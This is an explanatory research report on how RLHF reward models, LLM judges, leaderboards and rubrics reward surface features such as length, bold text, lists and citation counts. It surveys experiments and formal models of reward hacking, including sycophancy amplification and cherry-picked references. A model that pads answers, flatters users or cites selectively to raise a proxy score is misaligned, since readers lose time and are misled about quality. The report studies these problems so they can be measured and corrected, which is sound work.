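# Length, formatting and citation counts as stand-ins for usefulness in AI reward design, and why they persist

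## How length, formatting and citations became measures of a good answer

Developers can't directly measure how useful an answer is, so they train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, using stand-ins for usefulness. These include a paid rater's choice, a website visitor's vote or a score from another language model. Researchers have repeatedly found that answers do better on these stand-ins when they are longer, have more formatting or cite more sources, even when they are no more useful. They have continued to find this in newer methods, years after the first reports.

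Suppose a user asks two chatbots how many official time zones mainland China has. One replies in two sentences that there is only one, Beijing time, which is eight hours ahead of UTC. The other writes 350 words under bold headings, lists five zones with their offsets, adds a paragraph on Xinjiang and links to nine web pages. The pages are real, but the ones about five zones describe the system used before 1949, so the long answer is wrong. A hurried rater who knows about Beijing time picks the short answer at once. One who doesn't can read the linked pages or judge by appearance, and the long answer looks more carefully checked.

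Length, lists, bold text, citations and the number of points covered can all be counted without understanding the answer. A *richness proxy* is a countable surface feature like these that a reward or ranking uses as a stand-in for usefulness. Many questions need a long answer, so length is a richness proxy only when extra words raise the score regardless of what they say.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

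Preference data are records of choices like the one above: a question, two answers, and a note of which answer a person or a model judged better. Developers use them to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version, in which *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to question *x*:

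$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by a point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, but the formula doesn't include the raters' reasons. If raters picked the long time-zone answer because of its links, and did the same on other questions, a score that rises with the number of links will fit their choices well.

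In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer next trains the language model itself, called the policy, to write answers that earn high scores. The objective normally subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the policy's starting point, because a reward model is only dependable on answers similar to its training examples. A simpler method, best-of-*n*, samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training the policy. Both methods select for whatever raises the score. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while true quality stagnates or falls.

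### Summaries, references and the ChatGPT launch note

Before length became the issue, OpenAI researchers ran into a related problem with copying. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarize text. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention penalizing copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some labelers also looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. The labelers' judgments were also not very reliable. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

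In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised labelers much more closely but ran into a problem with length. To limit its effect on the judgments, they kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The trained model still learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the model's summaries to the human ones by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

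In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often other people and the reward model ranked the edited version higher. Across all edits, people did so 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. People were somewhat less likely to recognize an improvement when it shortened the summary, and the reward model trained on human judgments showed a much larger drop. This doesn't mean the whole length effect is an error. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right length for a summary depends on how one trades brevity against coverage, and raters saw the greatest gain in coverage.

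Citations entered the training signal because they made answers easier to judge. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages in support of its answers. Raters could then judge whether a source backed a claim, which is far easier than finding out whether the claim is true, and they did not have to do independent research. A comparison still took about ten minutes on average. The full procedure had raters grade the trustworthiness of the sources and mark each claim for support and relevance, but for most of the project those steps were optional nine times out of ten. Training used only the final verdict on which answer was better overall, so it did not distinguish a rater who had traced every claim from one who had only glanced at the reference list. The guidance for that verdict put unsupported information first among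 the considerations and irrelevant information last, though it allowed irrelevance more weight in extreme cases.

Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. They also warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much. When they compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed the citations, partly because Reddit answers rarely have any and raters could have used them to identify WebGPT's answers. Even without citations, raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

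By 2022 OpenAI had a written rule against padding. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and reprints part of the instructions given to the labelers who evaluated it. According to these instructions, a helpful answer is not "overly long or rambling". Yet the paper lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the model's remaining mistakes. The rule may have come too late to affect training. The excerpt is from the final evaluations, and because the instructions changed during the project, the labelers who produced the training data may have worked from different wording.

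ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and in its launch note OpenAI (2022) conceded that the model was "often excessively verbose". OpenAI attributed this partly to a bias in the training data: "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". It also blamed over-optimization, which means training against a reward model past the point where its scores still track quality. The word "look" is important because OpenAI did not say that the answers trainers preferred were more comprehensive. It also did not say how much of the verbosity came from each cause, and a sentence in a list of limitations is thin evidence for either. Still, this is a developer's own account of its own data, and it put the problem on public record as chatbots became a mass product.

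### Leaderboards, judges and rubrics

Public leaderboards moved the comparison from hired raters to volunteers. In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a website where visitors type any question, see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one before learning the models' names. The first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, using the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. The top model had 1169 points and the eighth had 932, which implies that the top model should win about 80% of their meetings. Because the models are anonymous, a famous name can't sway the vote, but an answer's appearance still can, and each visitor applies whatever standard of "better" they like.

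Volunteers are free but slow, and several of the same researchers soon tested language models as a substitute. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". An LLM judge receives a question and the answers to it, and returns a grade or a verdict. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a judge can agree with people by sharing their weaknesses, so the figure is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

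The paper therefore includes a test for verbosity bias, which it defines as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded items before the originals, so that a list of five items became a list of ten with every point repeated. The judges Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

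All three of those judges are long out of date, but some newer ones still favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five more recent judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer answer, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete because the shorter one had been truncated, all five picked the longer one in at least 88% of cases. LLM judges evidently don't have to favour length, but a developer who picks one without testing it may well get one that does.

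From 2025 developers turned to rubrics, which spell out in advance what a good answer should contain. An early prominent case was OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, a model checked which ones an answer met, and the score was the share of available points earned (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Two months later *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the same idea to training. A language model wrote 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question from a reference answer, which avoided the expense of human annotation. The policy was then trained with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the others for the same question.

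*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic of a rubric reward. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the judge sets *g* to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and to 0 if it does not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the rubric for the time-zone question has four criteria: the answer says there is one official zone (weight 5), gives the offset of Beijing time (2), mentions that many people in Xinjiang informally keep another time (2), or claims that there are several official zones (−3). Avoiding that last claim earns 3 points. The short answer collects 5 + 2 + 3 out of 12, a reward of 0.83, and the long, wrong answer collects 2 + 2, a reward of 0.33. This is an improvement on the hurried rater, who may prefer the wrong answer. But adding a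 sentence about Xinjiang to the short answer raises its reward to 1.00, whether or not the person asking cared about Xinjiang. Unless some criterion penalizes surplus material, adding a true sentence cannot lower the reward.

OpenAI now corrects for answer length when it reports its models' scores. It explains in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that longer answers have "more opportunities to satisfy positive rubric criteria" and that length can inflate scores without making answers more useful in practice. It based the correction on how scores changed when it ran several models at different verbosity settings. On HealthBench's 100-point scale, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter answer gains at the same rate. The rate is 3.92 points on the hardest questions and 1.47 on the version for clinicians, where the adjustment lowers GPT-5.6 Sol from 56.6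 to 54.0.

### Four explanations

OpenAI researchers controlled for length in 2020, and OpenAI was still doing so in 2026, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain why richness proxies persist. Four explanations remain, and more than one can be true.

People may want fuller answers. If so, much of what researchers call bias would accurately reflect demand, and a penalty on length would make the product worse. The summaries that kept most of their lead after the length control in 2020 support this explanation, since they were better as well as longer. If it is right, raters with ample time and knowledge of the subject should still choose the longer answer.

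Raters may reward these features because they are easy to see. A rater can see in a second that an answer has nine links but needs minutes to check them. This explanation fits the trainers in OpenAI's launch note and the labelers who may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If it is right, the preference for display should shrink as checking gets easier, but an instruction sheet that forbids rambling shouldn't be expected to eliminate it.

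Another possibility, which puts less blame on raters, is that optimization amplifies small correlations in their preferences. In a public set of dialogue preferences from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. Park and colleagues trained a policy directly on those preferences, without a separate reward model, and its answers were about twice as long as those in the data. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that a policy learns surface features first under strong optimization because it can produce them more easily than better reasoning.

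Finally, developers compete on measures that favour showy answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, a later paper on the voting site, Chiang et al. report more than 240,000 votes and say that leading developers widely cite the leaderboard. A company whose terse model ranks a few places below a wordy rival has a reason to lengthen its answers, even if its own staff dislike padding. If companies respond this way, better raters and reward models would help only so far, and the extra length should persist until the public measure changes.

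## The theory of why learned rewards favour surface features

A model could learn a bias towards long answers in several ways. The preference data may not show whether raters wanted the length or something that came with it. Training may turn a slight bias into a large one, and the reward may leave out things that readers value, such as their time. Each explanation is supported by a mathematical argument, but some of these arguments assume much more than others.

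### Why preference data may not separate length from quality

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves its prediction unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the data therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that can differ from one question to the next. This shift does no harm in training, where the policy only has to choose among answers to the same question. The ambiguity is more serious when two features of the answers are correlated.

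Suppose the better answer in every recorded pair is also longer, by 100 tokens for each 0.1-point difference in quality. One reward model scores only quality, and another scores only length, at 0.1 points per 100 tokens. Both produce the same score gap on every pair, so they fit the recorded choices equally well, as does any weighted average of the two. Adding a million more pairs of the same kind would not change this. The models' predictions differ only on pairs that break the pattern. If one answer is 400 tokens longer but 0.2 points worse, the quality model predicts that raters will pick it 45% of the time, and the length model predicts 60%.

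Often more than one reward function fits the data equally well, even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this ambiguity for several sources of data, including comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The labels don't resolve it, because they don't record which quality decided a choice, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes.

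Real data do contain some long, poor answers and some short, good ones, which weakens the argument considerably. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and concise, which are rare but do exist. Enough data can separate the effects of two features unless they are perfectly correlated. In ordinary linear regression, the number of examples needed to estimate one feature's effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is its correlation with the other feature. This factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Separating the effects is harder in a reward model than in a regression because the model also has to learn the features themselves.

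Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that grades answers separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preference labels from a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two grades in the training data. On new answers with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% at a correlation of 0.9. On answers where the two grades were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on answers like the training data would have missed most of this drop in accuracy.

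Neither grade measures length, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about proxies such as length. But it shows that a reward model can credit the wrong feature even when the labels are unbiased. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes related work by Moya and colleagues, who trace reliance on irrelevant features to an average bias towards the feature in the data and to the feature's correlation with real quality. More careful raters would reduce the bias, but the correlation would remain as long as good answers tend to be longer.

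A different kind of data would help, such as pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. Differences among raters can also help. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under some technical assumptions, a model can recover the genuine qualities of an answer if every rater cares about all of them and no irrelevant feature sways every rater. Length could easily fail the last condition, since even a rater in a hurry can see which answer is longer.

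### How training enlarges a small bias

Once the reward model is fixed, the result of ideal training has a simple formula. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, the model before this stage of training, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller *β* means stronger optimization.

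Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers to a question. The short answer is 200 tokens long and has a true quality of 1.0, while the padded answer is 600 tokens long and has a true quality of 0.8. The proxy reward is the true quality plus 0.1 for every 100 tokens, so the short answer scores 1.2 and the padded one 1.4. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by *β* = 0.1 gives an exponent of 2, so the odds in favour of the padded answer are *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, and halving *β* would square those odds.

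| | Chance of the padded answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| *β* = 0.1 | 88% | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| *β* = 0.05 | 98% | 1.40 | 0.80 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the padded answer only 55% of the time. After training on that preference, the model almost always gives the padded answer. With no length bonus, the same training at *β* = 0.1 would have made it give the short answer 88% of the time and raised mean quality to 0.98.

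A value of *β* means little without the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing *β* by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank all answers identically and still produce different policies with the same *β*, if one model's scores are more spread out.

If the length bonus were below 0.05 per 100 tokens, the short answer would have the higher reward and stronger training would favour it. But many answers are about equally good, and then even a tiny bonus determines which has the higher reward. With a bonus of 0.01 per 100 tokens, an answer 400 tokens longer than an equally good one has a reward 0.04 higher, and at *β* = 0.01 the policy writes the longer answer 98% of the time. This is one way a 5% difference in length in Anthropic's dialogue preferences could have led to a doubling of length in the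 trained policy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any measurable behaviour *g*. With *β* defined as above (they use the symbol for its inverse), the change in the average of *g* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

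If *g* is the number of tokens, average length rises exactly when length is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the reference policy's answers. Under weak optimization, the change is roughly the covariance of length and reward, divided by *β*. For a proxy like the one in the example, this covariance is the covariance of length with true quality plus the bonus times the variance of length. These terms are −20 and +40 in the example, so answers get longer. But if longer answers were better on average, the quality term would also be positive and an unbiased reward would lengthen answers too, so a rise in length during training doesn't by itself show that the reward is biased.

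Shapira and colleagues checked the theorem's main prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. On those questions, best-of-*n* chose an agreeing reply more often as *n* grew, and on the rest it chose one less often. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the bias tested was towards agreement with the user rather than length, formatting or citation counts.

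Best-of-*n* also favours the padded answer. It selects the short answer only if all *n* samples are short. If each sample is equally likely to be short or padded, the padded answer is chosen 87.5% of the time with three samples and 98.4% with six. Only the ranking matters, so these percentages would be the same if the padded answer's reward were only slightly higher.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

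In the example, the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition around this possibility. Let *J*(*π*) be the average true reward of policy *π* and *J̃*(*π*) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) < \tilde{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

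A proxy is unhackable only if no change in behaviour that raises the proxy reward can lower the true one. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning just the attic, worth one point, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, raising the proxy reward can't lower the true one, at least for a robot that either always cleans a given room or never does.

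This guarantee can fail when policies are randomized. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its true reward is 1.9 and its proxy reward is 0.9. If it always cleans only the attic, both rewards are 1, so the proxy favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such randomized policies are possible, an unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement of that result by adding a condition on how the policies' behaviour differs.

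Language models sample their words at random, so the negative result applies to them. But nearly every proxy fails such a strict test, including good ones, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the policies that cause trouble, and it can't explain why length in particular keeps coming back.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. The fall from 0.90 to 0.82 would count if the proxy ranked answers to other questions well enough to correlate with quality overall.

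### Rewards that leave something out

The bias discussed so far is an error in how the reward scores an answer. Economists have long studied a different problem, in which the measure is accurate but incomplete. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws the worker's attention away from the others. They cite the argument that teachers whose pay depends on test scores would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and the risk that factory workers paid by the piece would sacrifice quality for volume.

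Their sharpest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured part, any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all available time into speed. Among contracts that pay in proportion to measured performance, the best one therefore pays no bonus. A fixed wage still gets some work done because the model assumes that people will do a certain amount without extra pay and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

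In training, *β* plays a part similar to the contractor's pay. A very large *β* keeps the policy close to the reference policy, as a fixed wage leaves the contractor's habits alone, while a small *β* is like a large bonus. This suggests that developers should optimize gently when the reward leaves out something vital, though doing so would also give up some real improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention freelance writers who are paid by the word, while staff reporters get a fixed wage. They explain such differences by ownership. Independent contractors keep the long-term value of their own assets, which balances the incentive to produce more now. For a writer, that asset is presumably a reputation. A policy in training has no comparable asset to offset a reward that rises with length.

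Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the economic model over to AI. They assume that quality has many dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training responds to the evaluation, and that the model has limited resources to divide. It follows that the unmeasured dimensions get too little. They also define a distortion index for each dimension *i*:

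$$D_i = \lambda \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

where *w* is the weight the developer really places on the dimension, *r* is its weight in the reward (zero if unmeasured), and *λ* is the degree to which the reward governs behaviour. If *λ* is 0.5 and the reward weights length three times too heavily, the index for length is 2, against 0.5 for anything unmeasured. Wang and Huang use the index to explain needlessly long answers. However, their model requires every weight *w* to be positive, so it can represent a reader who values length slightly but not one for whom extra length is a cost. Nor does an index above 1 guarantee too much of a feature, since other features may have higher indices and draw resources away from it.

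These models are also difficult to apply to length. A contractor who hurries has less time for detail, but a language model can add three paragraphs without making the first one less accurate. The extra paragraphs use up the reader's attention, which a reward usually doesn't take into account.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses omissions of this sort. People care about several attributes, the proxy includes only some of them, and a shared constraint forces trade-offs among them all. If optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome sets each to 5, for a total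 of 20. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14. Total value rises at first and then falls along the way, so early gains are weak evidence of how optimization will end.

A reward that counts the points an answer covers can also favour an answer that is too long. Suppose an answer could make five points, worth 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 to the reader, and the time spent reading each point is worth 2. The first three points are worth 18, or 12 after subtracting reading time. All five are worth 19.5, or 9.5 after subtracting reading time. A reward that measures the value of each point perfectly but ignores reading time still favours the longer answer, because 19.5 is more than 18. The rubric for the time-zone question also ignored reading time. Unlike an LLM judge, people who compare answers lose time by reading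 them, although a labeler paid for that time may mind less than a user would.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy makes people worse off without limit. That conclusion is too strong for padded answers, because the theorem requires that some attribute the proxy omits can fall very far, whereas readers can skim or stop reading and models have limits on output length. Both theorems also assume that optimization runs to completion, which the penalty on drift is meant to prevent.

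Adding reading time to the reward may not fix the problem, because the penalty per word also has to be right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose reward includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which the proxy can still lead to catastrophic outcomes.

### How large the effect is, and whether it is an error

Wang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their proxy compression hypothesis, which holds that a reward reduces many human values to one number and that optimization then exploits the distinctions this loses. They add that evaluators and policies adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, which can entrench shared blind spots. The hypothesis fits verbosity well but doesn't predict how much longer answers will get. The formulas can't predict this either until someone measures the bonus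 for length, the spread of the rewards and the range of answers the policy already writes. The bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens in the example is an assumption. Measuring the bonus on a fixed set of answers wouldn't be enough to judge a correction, because Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can't distinguish successful corrections from harmful ones.

The direction of the effect can also vary. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the reward gap between two types of answer depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If raters prefer the longer answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they prefer longer answers on average, but the learned reward favours shorter ones. Strong optimization also gives more weight to rare answers with extreme rewards, so a behaviour that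 declines under light training may increase under heavier training.

Some reward models favour brevity. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models for mathematics gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. Part of this difference may not reflect a preference for brevity, because the averages pool solutions to different problems. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across problems.

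The hardest question is how much of the preference for length is a preference for something useful. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. The better piece was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the attorneys' choices couldn't show whether they were responding to quality or length. Yang and colleagues then brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 repeat comparisons, in which they kept each excellent piece but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent piece by about as much as the original had been shorter. The attorneys then chose the excellent piece 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

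If the switch reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, length accounts for 13.3 points of the excellent pieces' original 20.3-point lead over chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 56% for the share not associated with length. The share associated with length is not necessarily bias. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and that rewriting to a word target may have changed their quality in other ways.

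The original comparisons also cast doubt on a fixed bonus per word. The attorneys chose the better piece 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences in length, and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded to which piece was longer but hardly at all to how much longer it was.

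## What audits and controlled tests of preference data show

Researchers can measure how much raters, judges and reward models favour length, lists or links. The easier way is an audit, which counts these features in the answers that won and lost past comparisons. In a controlled test, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same and see whether the verdict changes.

### Counting features in winning and losing answers

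Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, audited four large sets of preference data for seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, links, emojis, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged the answers in one set. GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. The largest set, RLHFlow, combines many public datasets. The preferred answers were longer on average in all four sets.

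| Preference data | Source of the verdicts | Pairs | Mean words, winning answers | Mean words, losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 700,000 | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 49,865 | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

People and GPT-4 both favoured length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people showed no such preference. Voters on Search Arena, which compares chatbots that search the web, did favour answers with more citations. These preferences were weakest in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 graded each answer there for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the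 average of those grades decided the winner.

None of these differences measures bias. In AlpacaEval, one answer in every pair comes from GPT-4, which was much better than most of the models it was compared with and also wrote long answers. When it beat a weak model that wrote short ones, the result counted in the audit as a win for the longer answer, even if length did not affect the verdict. The Chatbot Arena data have a similar problem because they mix answers from more than 70 models of very different ability.

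In some preference data, chosen and rejected answers are almost the same length. In the data audited by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But more than 70% of the answers in both groups were refusals, so these data are a poor guide to how people judge answers to ordinary questions.

Audits can also examine the reward models trained on preference data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained three reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, a dataset in which preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. The correlations between an answer's length and its reward were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39, so length accounted for between 3% and 15% of the variation in reward. All three models learned from the same preferences, so a difference this large suggests that the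 bias depends on the underlying language model as well as on the raters. These models are now outdated, and some current reward models penalize length instead.

An audit is more informative if it includes a separate measure of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for answers to clinical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to get worse ratings on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. Safety evidently doesn't explain why the longer answers won, but an audit can't rule out that they won because they were clearer or covered more of what the rater wanted to know.

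### Editing one feature at a time

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They removed a pattern from answers that contained it and had several models compare each original with its edited version, using 200 pairs per pattern. A model with no preference should favour the original about half the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and four open models, with ties counted as half a win. All five models are old, so the results describe judges as of 2024 rather than current ones.

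| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |

GPT-4 favoured all four features. Both versions came from the same answer, so the quality of the writer can't be the reason. The open models varied much more. FsfairX favoured the version with emojis only 15% of the time, which is as far from neutral as 85% would be. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favoured bold text 78% of the time, down from 96% for FsfairX, but it favoured lists 84% of the time, up from 69%.

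These percentages measure how consistently a model favours a feature, but not how strongly. If a reward model added 0.01 points for bold text, the bold version would win every time against an otherwise equal response. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus that small predicts that raters would choose the bold version only 50.25% of the time. The consistency still matters because training can amplify even a tiny bonus.

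Not every preference in the table is a mistake, because removing a link can take away a source that the reader might have wanted, whereas removing bold text leaves the words intact. The test also involved no human raters, so the evidence in *From Lists to Emojis* that people like bold text and lists comes only from the audit, which can't show whether people like these features for their own sake.

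Some features are harder to isolate because changing them means rewriting the whole answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of rewriting instructions. To test vagueness, one instruction was to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching on many aspects without much detail. The other was to write a more concrete version of about the same length that went deeper into the most relevant aspect. Otherwise, a preference for the vague version could have been a preference for the longer one. A rewrite can still change the tone or introduce an error, so this method isolates a feature less well than deleting asterisks does.

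### How little biased data a reward model needs

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model picks up a bias towards lists or bold text. For each feature, they removed every example containing it from UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in that feature and the answer with it was always labelled as better. A reward model trained without the added pairs favoured lists 51.0% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.70%. For bold text, the same amounts raised the rate from 57.5% to 61.0% and then to 88.0%.

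A few hundred pairs were therefore enough to create a strong bias. But these pairs were unusually effective for training because only the feature could explain the choice. In ordinary preference data, the answer with a list also differs in many other ways that could explain the rater's choice. The experiment is best read as a warning about small batches of data with a consistent quirk, such as the work of one labeler who always picks the answer with bold headings.

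Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the 57.5% that deleting every example with bold text doesn't fully remove the bias. If so, the remaining bias must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the language model they started with. But with 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

### Whether judges like length more than people do

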